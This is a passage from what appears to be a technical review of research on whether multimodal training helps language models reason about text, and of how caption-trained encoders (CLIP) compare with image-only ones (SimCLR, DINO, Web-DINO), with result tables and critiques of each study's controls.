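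A different training objective had more effect. Singh and colleagues made two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One copy, the teacher, received the drawing, while the student received only the code. The student learned to reproduce the teacher's activations at the point where an answer would begin. With $K$ layers, $d$ activations per layer, and $h_S^\ell$ and $h_T^\ell$ for the student's and teacher's activations at layer $\ell$, the loss for each example was

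$$L = \frac{1}{Kd}\sum_{\ell=1}^{K}\left\lVert \frac{h_S^\ell}{\lVert h_S^\ell\rVert} - \frac{h_T^\ell}{\lVert h_T^\ell\rVert}\right\rVert^2.$$

During this training, neither copy received the counting question or the correct counts, and no drawing had more than four shapes. The student still got better at counting from code, even with up to eight shapes. It usually beat both the original Qwen2.5-VL and the text-only model, though the improvement was modest when the prompt included examples. Its scores on other tests dropped slightly, from 72.5% to 70.1% on MMLU and from 60.3% to 59.1% on a group of common-sense tests.

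The student has to derive the visual information from the text, unlike a model that is given the picture along with the question. Singh and colleagues present their experiment as a proof of concept, and it lacks one important control. The student trained on thousands of these programs, while the models it beat did not. Training another copy on the same code with next-token prediction, or with drawings that don't match the code, would show how much of the gain came from the visual targets.

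### Whether the three findings are compatible

The findings of all three studies are compatible, because a model can improve at tasks that resemble its visual training without improving at unfamiliar ones. Qin and colleagues found better answers to questions about everyday objects in written scenes, which closely resemble the questions used in visual training. Singh and colleagues found no improvement at reconstructing shapes from coordinates, a skill of little use in answering questions about photographs.

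Zhang and colleagues' result could also hold if visually trained models reason no better than the text-only models they were built from. One network may rely on a direction for a task that another does equally well by other means. Even the text-only Qwen2.5 relied on the direction to some extent. Qwen2.5-VL could therefore depend on it for some spatial problems and still be no better than Qwen2.5 at counting shapes from code.

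The broader interpretations are harder to reconcile. Zhang and colleagues conclude that multimodal training changes how models reason about text, whereas Singh and colleagues conclude that it teaches models to attend to pictures when they are present but not to think visually about text. Singh and colleagues' conclusion rests mainly on one artificial task. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion depends on their direction carrying visual information, but a direction that separates words from image pieces may carry little more than the type of input. Applying Zhang and colleagues' intervention to the shape-counting task would test both claims. The released models may score too low on the code for a further drop to mean much, but a drop would be easier to interpret in Singh and colleagues' student, which scores higher after learning to imitate the activations produced by a drawing.

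## Training on text and images together from the start

Developers can also train a single network on text and images from random starting weights, instead of adding images to a finished language model. This approach, called native multimodal pretraining, lets an experimenter control all of the network's training data, which the before-and-after comparisons of finished models did not allow. For example, an experimenter can train two networks on the same text throughout and include images for only one of them.

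### Replacing the pictures with padding

*More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison at six model sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters (the weights that process a given token). The models are mixture-of-experts networks, which divide many of their layers into small subnetworks called experts and use only a few of them for each token.

The training data contained 250 billion tokens of plain text and 75 billion multimodal tokens, including image patches, from captioned images and web pages that mix text with images. A single layer turned each patch into an embedding, without a pretrained image network.

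At each size, the team trained an image model, which received the image patches, and a padding model, which received the same meaningless embedding at every image position. Both models had the same architecture, text, data order, number of tokens and optimiser settings. The padding also kept each word at the same position in the sequence for both models, a control that Hotta and colleagues could not get to work in their small models.

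Both models learned by next-token prediction, and the loss counted only text tokens, so neither had to predict an image. Wu and colleagues measured the benefit of the pictures as

$$\text{gap} = \frac{L_{\text{padding}} - L_{\text{image}}}{L_{\text{image}}},$$

calculated separately for plain text and for text that accompanies images. A positive gap means that the image model predicted the words better.

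### Plain text and text beside pictures

The pictures made practically no difference to how well the models predicted plain text. The gap averaged −0.006% and ranged from −0.095% to 0.128%. Average scores on 15 general language tests were also close, at 46.3 for the largest image model and 45.8 for its padding counterpart.

On text paired with images, the gap grew from 3.35% to 8.09% as the compute spent on multimodal data rose about 24-fold. It grew roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.256, so doubling the compute widened the gap by about a fifth. Part of the growth comes from measuring the gap as a percentage of the loss, which falls as models improve. For that effect to explain the whole increase, the loss would have had to fall by nearly 60%, which is unlikely over this range of compute.

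The growth makes sense in terms of mutual information. For perfect predictors, the gap would be $I(T;V)/H(T \mid V)$, the information the pictures provide about the words divided by the uncertainty about the words that remains once the pictures are known. This limit depends only on the data. A small network extracts only some of the information a photograph contains about its caption, and a larger or longer-trained one extracts more.

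### Spatial questions without pictures

We would expect a photograph to help a model predict its caption, but it is less obvious whether the image model also does better without a picture. Wu and colleagues tested this on 15 text-only benchmarks of spatial and physical reasoning. The models saw five worked examples and reasoned in writing before answering. Averaged over six groups of tasks, the largest image model scored 44.25% and the largest padding model scored 39.87%.

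The table gives the group averages for these two models at the end of training, and the average gap over 13 checkpoints saved during training.

| Task group | Image model (%) | Padding model (%) | Final gap | Average gap during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning how to stack blocks | 27.6 | 21.0 | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| Locating and counting objects | 40.0 | 33.5 | 6.5 | 2.9 |
| Following or finding routes | 44.6 | 42.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
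| Geometry | 48.1 | 44.0 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Spatial relations | 44.0 | 41.2 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Everyday physical knowledge | 61.2 | 57.5 | 3.7 | −0.3 |

The image model did better on every group of tasks at the end of training, but it led consistently during training on only the first three. Wu and colleagues suggest that the tasks in those three groups require a model to keep track of an arrangement or update it step by step, while the others can more often be solved with verbal rules and general knowledge. They say this doesn't establish a mechanism.

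The final scores probably overstate the typical benefit. Across the 13 checkpoints, the overall gap averaged only 1.9 points, and the padding model was slightly ahead at three. On block stacking, the gap went from 0.3 to 16.0 to 6.6 points over the last three checkpoints, so stopping training a little earlier could have given a different impression.

The gap didn't grow steadily with model size either.

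| Active parameters | Image model (%) | Padding model (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 million | 15.41 | 15.10 | 0.31 |
| 128 million | 24.28 | 20.66 | 3.62 |
| 340 million | 25.01 | 25.03 | −0.02 |
| 590 million | 28.13 | 26.97 | 1.16 |
| 874 million | 30.27 | 29.05 | 1.22 |
| 3 billion | 44.25 | 39.87 | 4.38 |

Most of the gap at 128 million parameters came from geometry and physical knowledge, where the largest model showed no lasting benefit. The smallest models' scores are barely interpretable. They scored 11.9% and 23.7% on the physical knowledge test, where guessing between the two options would score about 50%, so many of their replies can't have contained a usable answer.

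Wu and colleagues trained each model only once, so the 4.38-point difference could be no more than the usual variation between two runs of the same recipe. The padding model led by a similar margin, 4.2 points, on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks that also supplied three of the spatial tests. The steady advantage in block stacking during training is better evidence than any single score, although successive checkpoints of one run aren't independent.

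The stacking errors suggest a more specific explanation for the gain. A model has to list every move needed to build a tower, and one illegal move or missing block counts as failure. Out of 1,964 responses each, the image model succeeded on 542 and the padding model on 413. The padding model wrote 1,121 plans in which every move was legal but the tower was wrong or unfinished, and 73% of these had fewer moves than the shortest possible solution. The image model wrote only 523 legal plans that failed, but it made an illegal move in 882 responses, compared with 427 for the padding model. Many of these moves were attempts to pick up a block with another on top of it.

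Wu and colleagues think the image model may organise the target arrangement or the sequence of moves better, without carrying it out reliably. The counts fit equally well if the image model tends to write longer plans, because it would then finish more towers and also have more opportunities to make an illegal move.

### Adding pictures and captions to a fixed amount of text

*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same team, reported a larger spatial benefit from a less controlled comparison. Every model trained on 250 billion tokens of plain text, and some also trained on 25, 50 or 75 billion multimodal tokens. The added data included captions as well as pictures and also lengthened training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pictures.

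On SpatialEval, which describes mazes and maps in words, the largest text-only model scored 35.95% and the one trained with 75 billion multimodal tokens scored 41.43%. The paper presents this as evidence that spatial knowledge transfers from images to text. But the text-only model had scored 40.28% at the previous checkpoint, so here too the size of the benefit depends heavily on the checkpoint.

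The text-only model is still a useful third comparison for the padding experiment. The two papers appear to use the same image model, since their language scores for it agree to within 0.01 points at every checkpoint. On the 15 language tests the papers share, the largest text-only model averages 45.4, the padding model 45.8 and the image model 46.3.

The padding experiment used different prompts for the SpatialEval tasks, but the image model averaged about the same with both sets, at 41.4% and 42.0%. The padding model averaged 39.1%, about halfway between the image model and the text-only model, which averaged 36.0%. The captions and additional training perhaps produced half of the original benefit, though this estimate is rough because scores swung between checkpoints.

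Captions also seem to explain a small benefit for ordinary text. Wu and colleagues fitted curves to the losses and estimated that a model with the full multimodal data needed about 10% less compute on plain text to reach a given plain-text loss. Its total compute was still 17% higher because it also had to process the multimodal data. The padding model predicted plain text just as well as the image model, so the reduction must come mainly from the words beside the pictures. Captions harmed grammar in Hotta and colleagues' experiment, but in that experiment the captions replaced half of the ordinary text instead of adding to it.

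### Did padding change the data or the objective?

If the objective is the loss together with its targets, then the padding experiment shows an effect of the data, because both models used the same loss to predict the same words and differed only in their input.

The same loss can reward different things when the input changes. Pictures change the best predictor of a caption, and only the image model can lower its loss by linking "left" to one side of a picture. One can argue that this changes the objective, but new text also changes the best predictor. It is clearer to keep the definition, because if every such change counted as a new objective, we could no longer distinguish data from objective.

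The plain-text results fit this view. The best predictor of plain text is the same for both models, and their losses were nearly equal. Any real gain in spatial reasoning must have come from what the image model learned on captions and mixed documents. Such a gain could easily leave the average loss unchanged, because few sentences in ordinary text depend on how objects are arranged.

The gap could also mean that padding did harm. A model trained with padding must predict words such as "left" and "red" without the picture that shows which word is correct, so it might learn to guess at details. The text-only model's lower scores don't suggest this happened, but that comparison is rough. Replacing the padding with shuffled photographs would be another check, because any remaining advantage of correctly matched pictures would have to come from the match.

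Wu and colleagues didn't examine the models' activations, so they leave the internal mechanism open. Their model pairs are well suited to a test of whether training on images changed the representations of plain text. The test would compare how the two models in a pair represent the same text, with a second image model trained from a different seed as the baseline.

### Training a model to generate images

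Giving the network an image to predict changes the objective under any definition. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, trained models from scratch to predict words and generate images. A frozen image network first turns a picture into a set of vectors $z_0$. The training procedure mixes them with random noise $\epsilon$, in a proportion set by a random number $t$ between 0 and 1:

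$$z_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,z_0.$$

The model receives the mixture and has to predict the direction from the noise to the picture, $z_0 - \epsilon$. With $v_\theta$ for its prediction, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{next token}} + 3\,\lVert v_\theta - (z_0 - \epsilon) \rVert^2,$$

averaged over pictures and noise levels. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and follows its predicted direction in 25 steps.

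Tong and colleagues compared a model trained on 520 billion tokens of text with models trained on that much text plus about as many multimodal tokens. Adding video without captions left perplexity on held-out web text unchanged or slightly better. Adding captioned images gave the worst perplexity of the mixtures they tried. On a separate collection of notes, which resembled the training text less, all the multimodal models did somewhat worse than the text-only one.

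Tong and colleagues suspect that the wording of the captions is responsible, rather than the pictures. Computer-written captions and captions from a stock-photo library differed more from ordinary web text than captions from the web did, and they led to worse perplexity. Three caption sources are too few to establish a trend, but the explanation agrees with the results of Hotta and colleagues.

In another set of runs, Tong and colleagues combined different amounts of text and multimodal data. More text improved image generation for any fixed amount of visual training, while more visual data barely affected text performance. Each comparison added both new data and a loss on that data, so it doesn't separate the effect of generating images from that of seeing them.

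The team also recorded which experts processed which tokens in a mixture-of-experts model with 13.5 billion parameters. Most experts came to specialise in text, although training encouraged an even spread of work. Later layers contained more experts that handled images or both kinds of input. The model used nearly the same experts to describe images as to generate them, with a correlation of at least 0.90 between the two patterns of use. This suggests that the two tasks share much of the network, but some overlap is expected because both process image tokens from the same frozen encoder. The correlation also doesn't show whether the experts compute the same things in both tasks.

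### Transfer between text and vision is uneven

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) measures each direction of transfer separately. Its models were trained with a similar combination of next-token prediction and image generation. In each experiment, the training data for one ability stayed fixed at 50 billion tokens while the data for another increased from zero to 200 billion.

| Added training | Effect on text | Effect on understanding images | Effect on generating images |
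|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | – | Better on all groups of tests | Better |
| Captioning images | Slightly worse | – | Better |
| Generating images | Small changes, no clear trend | Small changes, no clear trend | – |

Text helped vision far more than image generation helped either of the other abilities. Some of this difference comes from the tests. Models answer questions about images in words, after further training on such questions, and usually generate images from written prompts, so better language skills help with both. The decrease in loss when models generated images without a prompt is stronger evidence that text helps vision, because that task involves no text.

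Even there, the benefit need not come from knowledge about the world. A further experiment in the study paired image generation with different kinds of text. Meaningless text made of repeated single letters reduced the image loss more than real web pages did.

Training on images also improved text prediction in some cases. Training a model to generate images of a single solid colour, alongside ordinary text, lowered its text perplexity by 0.211 compared with text-only training. Random noise lowered it by 0.183, but video raised it by 0.052 and natural photographs by 0.075. A solid colour contains almost nothing that could help a model understand language, so the image loss must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the shared weights develop.

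These tests come closer than the padding experiment to isolating the objective because they include a control model that processed the second kind of data but gave its loss a weight of zero. Its results were very similar to those of a model trained without that data. Passing the extra data through the network therefore made little difference, and the changes came from having to predict it. However, all the runs used the same random seed, so the smaller differences in perplexity could be due to chance.

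The effect of the solid-colour images on text depended on the architecture. The improvement of 0.211 came from a network with separate feed-forward layers for text and images. These layers process each token on its own, between the attention layers that combine information across tokens. When text and images shared all the weights, perplexity was 0.272 worse than with text alone, so an experiment with only this network would have suggested that generating images harms language. When they shared none, the images had almost no effect. The study concludes that shared attention helps the two tasks support each other, while shared feed-forward layers make them compete for capacity. The networks with separate layers also have more weights in total, although each token uses the same number.

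### Removing a single concept

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* tests transfer more directly, using computer-drawn scenes of simple objects. The experimenters removed a concept, such as yellow or "behind and to the right", from the training data for one visual task but kept it in the data for the other. They then tested the model on the task that lacked the concept and compared it with a model that had never encountered the concept.

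Colours and shapes didn't transfer between understanding and generation in either direction. A model that could answer questions about yellow objects was no better at drawing one than a model that had never been trained on the word. Spatial relations, sizes and numbers of objects transferred partly from understanding to generation. From generation to understanding, only counting showed a slight benefit.

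Further training revealed knowledge that these tests had missed. When the experimenters reintroduced the missing colour or shape, models that had already learned to draw it learned to answer questions about it faster. Their accuracy over 2,000 training steps averaged 13 to 27 percentage points higher than that of models that had not learned to draw it. Learning to answer questions about a colour gave models almost no advantage in learning to draw it, and for shapes the advantage was small.

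A representation can therefore contain useful information that the model can't yet apply to another task. The model evidently learned to distinguish colours through the image-generation loss, but it learned to connect those distinctions to the right answers only when trained on questions.

### Starting with text alone

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* also examines what happens when images are added later in training. Five models first trained on different amounts of text, from 0 to 800 billion tokens, and then on the same 200 billion tokens of mixed text and images. In every model, the feed-forward layers for images started from random weights. After a longer text-only phase, these layers produced weaker activations, and the model attended less to image patches when describing or generating images.

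The study calls this "vision laziness" and suggests that a well-trained language model relies on what it has already learned about text instead of learning to use the picture. But weaker activations don't necessarily contain less information. A linear probe would be a better test of what the layers encode.

In a separate experiment, visual test scores fell as the text-only phase grew longer, but total training was fixed at one trillion tokens. The model trained on images from the start received 500 billion tokens of visual data, while the one with the longest text-only phase received only 100 billion. The decline could therefore reflect less visual training as well as a later start.

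## Training image models with captions or with images alone

An image encoder is a network that turns a picture into vectors. CLIP trains one by matching photographs to their captions, while SimCLR and DINO use images alone, comparing altered copies of the same photograph. Developers can connect any of these encoders to a language model.

### How CLIP, SimCLR and DINO work

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which trains an image encoder and a text encoder together. Each training step takes a batch of captioned photographs and compares every photograph with every caption. The loss is the average of two terms, both using the general contrastive formula. One is low when the model picks the right caption for each photograph, and the other is low when it picks the right photograph for each caption. Radford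 and colleagues used 400 million pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768.

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, which needs no captions. SimCLR makes two versions of each photograph by random cropping, colour changes and blurring, and a similar contrastive loss trains the network to match versions of the same photograph.

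The choice of alterations determines what the network can ignore. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, and Chen and colleagues found that colour histograms were enough to tell photographs apart, so a network could match crops without learning anything about objects. Strengthening the colour changes from an eighth of the default to the default raised the accuracy of a linear probe on ImageNet from 59.6% to 63.2%, but lowered the accuracy of a network trained on labels from 77.0% to 75.7%. The alterations are as much a part of the objective as of the data, because they determine which pairs count as matching in the loss.

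DINO, introduced by Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, doesn't compare a photograph with other photographs at all. It trains one network, the student, to reproduce the output of another, the teacher:

1. The procedure cuts two large crops and several small ones from a photograph and randomly alters their colours and sharpness.
2. The teacher receives only the large crops and turns each into a probability distribution $P_t$ over a set of outputs that have no assigned meaning.
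3. The student receives all the crops and produces its own distribution $P_s$ for each. For a teacher crop $x$ and a different student crop $x'$, the loss is $-\sum_k P_t(x)_k \log P_s(x')_k$.
4. Only the student learns from the loss. The teacher's weights follow as a slow average of the student's, $\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_s$, with $\lambda$ at 0.996 or higher.

The two networks could agree perfectly by giving the same output for every photograph. To prevent this, DINO subtracts a running average from the teacher's outputs, which stops any one dimension from dominating, and sharpens the resulting distribution, which stops it from becoming uniform.

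### CLIP's head start

CLIP encoders clearly outperformed DINO encoders on visual question answering, which tests whether a model can answer written questions about an image. Researchers often credited this lead to language, but CLIP had also trained on far more images. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) count 400 million images shown 32 times each for CLIP, and 1.28 million shown 300 times each for DINO. CLIP's image collection was therefore over 300 times as large, and CLIP processed 33 times as many images, counting repeats.

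DINO and CLIP also trained on different images. DINO's came from ImageNet, where most photographs show an object, while CLIP's came from the web, where pictures often contain labels, signs and diagrams. Three controlled studies have since tried to separate the effect of the captions from that of these other differences.

### When captions help and when they hurt

In *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022) compared CLIP with SimCLR because both use a contrastive loss. They trained the same image network, a ResNet-50, on the same photographs, altered in the same ways, and tuned each method's settings. They then used linear probes to measure how well the frozen representations worked for 12 new classification tasks, such as recognising aircraft, flowers or textures.

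The comparison had to use the same image alterations for both models. With only CLIP's usual resizing and cropping, average accuracy fell by 10% for CLIP and by 50% for SimCLR, so comparing them under those settings would have greatly exaggerated the value of captions. Even with matched alterations, CLIP still needed a separate text network and had half as many non-matching examples per batch.

The first comparison used COCO, a set of about 120,000 photographs, each with five careful captions written by paid annotators. SimCLR averaged 56.0% on the new tasks and CLIP averaged 57.5%. CLIP's score rose to 61.3% when training drew one of the five captions at random each time a photograph appeared. SimCLR already trains on a newly altered version of the photograph each time, so CLIP with five captions is arguably the fairer match.

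CLIP could score lower than a model trained on images alone when the photographs were captioned less carefully. Santurkar and colleagues used Conceptual Captions, whose captions are filtered descriptions from web pages, and YFCC, whose captions are the titles people gave their photographs on Flickr. They then replaced the captions with ones written by BLIP, an already trained captioning model. The scores below are for 100,000 photographs from each collection.

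| Training | Conceptual Captions (%) | YFCC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, no captions | 55.9 | 55.5 |
| CLIP, original captions | 53.1 | 34.7 |
| CLIP, one BLIP caption per photograph | 53.7 | 54.8 |
| CLIP, five BLIP captions per photograph | 57.8 | 58.8 |

SimCLR did about equally well on both collections, while CLIP's score depended heavily on the text. A Flickr title often adds something the photograph doesn't show, such as an occasion or a joke, so a network learns little about the objects in view by matching the title to the picture. Santurkar and colleagues estimate that one image-caption pair from COCO was as useful for training as two from Conceptual Captions or five from YFCC.

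Variation in the captions also affected the score. For COCO, the team built artificial captions from lists of the objects in each photograph. Captions that named every object, using consistent terms, gave 59.2%, better than a single human caption. Naming only some of the objects lowered the score to 57.7%, and also varying the terms lowered it to 56.6%. Drawing from five of these incomplete, varied captions per photograph recovered most of the loss.

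More data could make up for poor captions. CLIP overtook SimCLR at roughly 50,000 photographs on COCO, 200,000 on Conceptual Captions and 500,000 on YFCC. SimCLR gained little from more photographs beyond a certain point, and Santurkar and colleagues concluded that a caption can be worth more than any number of images. They trained on at most two million photographs and used one fairly small network, so their conclusion went well beyond their evidence.

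### The same two billion images

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, with a thousand times as many images. They took two billion image-caption pairs from MetaCLIP, an open reconstruction of the kind of data used to train CLIP. They trained CLIP models on the pairs and image-only models on the images alone. The image-only models, which they call Web-DINO, were trained with DINOv2, a later version of DINO. Both kinds of model used vision transformers with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

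To test an encoder, the team froze it, attached it to the language model Llama-3 8B Instruct through a small adapter, and trained the adapter and the language model on questions about images. The 16 benchmarks fall into four equally weighted groups. The table gives the overall average and the averages for two groups, one that tests reading text and charts and the other that tests close visual inspection, such as seeing how objects are arranged in space. The group averages come from Fan and colleagues' scores on individual benchmarks.

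| Parameters | Overall, Web-DINO | Overall, CLIP | Text and charts, Web-DINO | Text and charts, CLIP | Visual inspection, Web-DINO | Visual inspection, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 49.0 | 52.3 | 23.3 | 36.5 | 55.6 | 54.2 |
| 2 billion | 50.8 | 53.0 | 26.8 | 36.1 | 56.4 | 55.0 |
| 3 billion | 51.7 | 53.2 | 28.3 | 36.8 | 58.7 | 55.4 |
| 5 billion | 52.8 | 52.5 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 59.8 | 54.8 |
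| 7 billion | 53.9 | 53.0 | 31.4 | 35.3 | 61.5 | 55.4 |

The image-only models improved with each increase in size, while CLIP hardly changed and fell behind at 5 billion parameters. At 7 billion, the image-only Web-DINO was still four points behind CLIP on text and charts. It had caught up overall by outscoring CLIP on other tasks, mainly visual inspection.

In this experiment, CLIP's overall lead of 3.3 points at 1 billion parameters came entirely from reading text, not from the general understanding of meaning that researchers had credited. CLIP led by 13.2 points in the reading group, which contributes 3.3 points to the average of the four groups, and the differences in the other three cancel out.

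More of the same training narrowed the remaining gap, but it also changed which information was easy to extract. When the largest Web-DINO model was trained on eight billion images instead of two billion, its text-and-chart score rose from 31.4 to 39.4, and Fan and colleagues report that it caught up with CLIP on text and charts. However, its score on a linear probe that labels the regions of a scene fell from 49.1 to 42.1, and its visual inspection score fell from 61.5 to 59.1.

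The choice of training images also had a large effect. Web-DINO models trained on ImageNet scored about 46 at every size, so the gains from larger models depended on the web images. Masked autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing hidden parts of an image, also improved with size when trained on the web images.

Both methods trained on the same images, but each kept its usual settings, with batches of 3,072 images for Web-DINO and 32,768 for CLIP. Over two billion images, that is around 650,000 weight updates for Web-DINO and 61,000 for CLIP. Fan and colleagues also used the same settings at every model size, so CLIP might have failed to improve because its settings suit smaller models. With one run per size, a one-point difference between neighbouring scores is weak evidence of a real difference. The evidence is stronger for Web-DINO's steady improvement across five sizes than for the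 exact size at which it overtakes CLIP.

### Choosing images that contain text

Fan and colleagues suspected that the image-only models had learned to read from text in the images. They used a small vision-language model to select images with readable text, which made up 50.3% of the collection, and a stricter set of charts, tables and documents, which made up 1.3%. They then trained 2-billion-parameter Web-DINO models on each set. Every model processed two billion images in total, including repeats, so training on the stricter set of roughly 26 million images meant processing each one about 77 times.

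| Model (2 billion parameters) | Images used | Overall | Text and charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | All | 53.0 | 36.1 |
| Web-DINO | All | 50.8 | 26.8 |
| Web-DINO | Images with text | 53.4 | 33.2 |
| Web-DINO | Charts, tables and documents | 53.7 | 40.4 |

Changing the images raised Web-DINO's reading score by 13.6 points, more than its 9.3-point gap with CLIP on the full collection. An encoder therefore doesn't need caption training to learn to recognize text. The overall score for the middle set is less reliable, because the score on one of the 16 benchmarks, MathVista, rose from 15.9 to 31.4 and then fell back to 14.5 for the strictest set. Without that rise, the overall score would have been about 52.4, below CLIP's.

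No CLIP model was trained on the charts and documents with their captions. Such a model might also have improved, and it would show whether captions still help when the images are full of text. The filter also brings in language indirectly, because a model trained on language selected the images.

### Matched small encoders

Liu and colleagues trained CLIP and DINO at a much smaller scale, but under more similar conditions. Both models used the same vision transformer, ViT-B/16, with about 85 million parameters. They were trained for 20 passes over the same 10 million images from the DataComp collection, with the same optimiser and step-size schedule.

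Linear probes gave similar results for broad categories and mixed results for fine distinctions.

| Probe task | CLIP (%) | DINO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 categories | 65.8 | 66.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 broad categories | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| Car models | 74.7 | 54.1 |
| Bird species | 52.3 | 43.0 |
| Flower species | 78.7 | 80.7 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that captions help with fine-grained recognition, but the flowers are an exception. Perhaps people selling or showing off a car nearly always name the model, while people captioning a flower more often write "flower". The study did not examine how often the captions name each kind of thing.

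To compare the representations directly, the team searched for pairs of images whose embeddings were very similar in one encoder (a cosine similarity above 0.8) but not in the other (below 0.5). Pairs that were similar only in CLIP tended to share a type of object or some written text, while pairs that were similar only in DINO tended to share colours or a visual style. Because the team searched specifically for these differences, the results don't show how often they occur.

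Liu and colleagues measured the difference in two small follow-up tests. For images of different letters and digits, the average similarity was 0.713 in CLIP and 0.877 in DINO, so CLIP kept the characters further apart. For repeating patterns such as grids and dots, it was 0.497 in CLIP and 0.478 in DINO. The result for characters is convincing enough, but the gap of 0.019 for patterns is tiny, and they report no measure of spread.

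Neither test varied colour, so the finding that DINO responds more to colour depends on the selected pairs. The finding is a little surprising because DINO's standard training recipe randomly changes colours to stop the network from relying on them. These changes may be too mild to remove colour as a clue, while CLIP may retain less colour information because captions often leave colour out.

Liu and colleagues then built each encoder into LLaVA-1.5 and tested it on 20 multiple-choice question-answering benchmarks, using both Vicuna-7B and Qwen2-7B as the language model.

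| Benchmarks | CLIP, Vicuna (%) | DINO, Vicuna (%) | CLIP, Qwen2 (%) | DINO, Qwen2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 46.2 | 46.2 | 57.9 | 54.0 |
| Reasoning | 41.2 | 41.5 | 47.7 | 47.6 |
| Documents and charts | 33.2 | 33.1 | 40.6 | 39.9 |
| Reading text in images | 47.5 | 40.0 | 51.4 | 47.6 |
| Average of all 20 | 41.4 | 40.7 | 49.7 | 47.7 |

With Vicuna, the only substantial difference was in reading text, where CLIP led by 7.5 points. Only two of the 20 benchmarks test this, so the lead adds 0.75 points to the average, nearly the whole gap between the encoders. Two changes to CLIP's training had effects of about the same size. Replacing its loss with that of SigLIP, a variant that evaluates each image-caption pair separately, lowered the average to 40.8%, and using an already trained language model as the text encoder lowered it to 40.5%.

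### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Fan and colleagues conclude that training on images alone can match training with captions, while Liu and colleagues conclude that captions help an encoder represent objects and text better. Their measurements conflict much less than their conclusions do.

| | Fan and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size of encoder | 1 to 7 billion parameters | About 85 million parameters |
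| Training images | 2 billion, each shown once | 10 million, each shown 20 times |
| Image-only method | DINOv2 | DINO |
| Share of benchmarks on reading text | A quarter, including charts | A tenth, with charts counted separately |
| Main evidence | Answers to questions | Answers, linear probes and similarity between images |

In Fan and colleagues' smaller models, and in Liu and colleagues' experiment with Vicuna, CLIP's overall advantage came almost entirely from reading text. With Qwen2, CLIP also led on general questions, which accounted for more of its advantage than reading did. The disagreement is mostly about larger scales, which Liu and colleagues did not test. They call training on billions of images a necessary next step and cite Fan and colleagues' work as addressing it. An image-only network has to learn from pixels alone that the differences between letters matter, which probably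 takes many examples and a lot of capacity. When a caption repeats the words in a picture, reading them helps CLIP match the two from early in training.

The results on charts and documents are less consistent. CLIP scored much higher than DINO among Fan and colleagues' smaller models, but the two scored about the same in Liu and colleagues' experiment with Vicuna. Liu and colleagues' encoders may have been too weak to read small print, in which case both would score poorly however they were trained.

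The studies also measured different things. Fan and colleagues mainly measured how well a system answers questions after its language model has trained on the encoder's output. A language model with 8 billion parameters can learn to use information that the encoder stores in an awkward form, much as a complex probe can. Equal scores therefore show that both encoders supply enough information to answer the questions, but not that they organise it in the same way. Fan and colleagues did compare Web-DINO's representations with those of language models, and found that the two became more alike when Web-DINO was trained on more images, but did not include CLIP in that comparison.

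Two results show how an average can hide such differences. The largest encoders in Fan and colleagues' study were within a point of each other overall, but one was four points better at text and the other six points better at visual inspection. In Liu and colleagues' study, the same CLIP and DINO encoders were level on general questions when paired with Vicuna, but 3.9 points apart when paired with Qwen2. Qwen2 evidently used something in CLIP's representations that Vicuna did not. Running Liu and colleagues' letter and pattern tests on the 7-billion-parameter encoders would show whether the representations become more alike with scale or only the scores do.

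### Captions as data and as targets

All three studies gave both methods the same images, but only CLIP received the captions. Captions change the objective, since they define what the image encoder must match. They also bring in information. SimCLR and DINO compute their targets from the photograph itself. For any fact $F$, such as the model of a car, an altered copy $t(x)$ of photograph $x$ can reveal no more than the original:

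$$I(F; t(x)) \le I(F; x).$$

A caption can include things that its writer knows but the pixels don't show. Captions can also connect photographs that look nothing alike by using the same word for both. If each caption were replaced with its own random code, CLIP's loss would still reward telling the photographs apart, but nothing would connect two pictures of the same kind of car. Language supervision therefore changes the training target and also adds a second dataset, the captions. Training a captioned model and an image-only model on the same images controls for neither difference.

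Some experiments change either the loss or the captions and keep the other fixed. Radford and colleagues trained on the same image-caption pairs with different losses. A model that predicted which words a caption contained, ignoring their order, learned to recognise ImageNet categories three times as fast as one that generated the caption word by word. Switching from predicting the words to matching whole captions made learning another four times faster. Santurkar and colleagues kept the photographs and the loss but replaced the Flickr titles with BLIP captions, which raised accuracy by 20 points. However, BLIP had already learned from other captions, so its descriptions also passed on knowledge from outside the experiment, as BERT did in vokenization.

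Models trained on images alone can also learn something about what words mean. Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, drew 1,561 words, names and invented words on photographs and measured which ones an encoder represents as similar. They tested DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, which is trained without captions or labels. In its two largest versions, 60% of country names had their capital among the ten nearest words, compared with 55% for a small CLIP model and 2% for an untrained network. Similar spelling can't explain this, since "germany" and "berlin" look quite different. The two DINOv3 versions did worse on synonyms, finding 6% and 10% of them, compared with 20% for CLIP.

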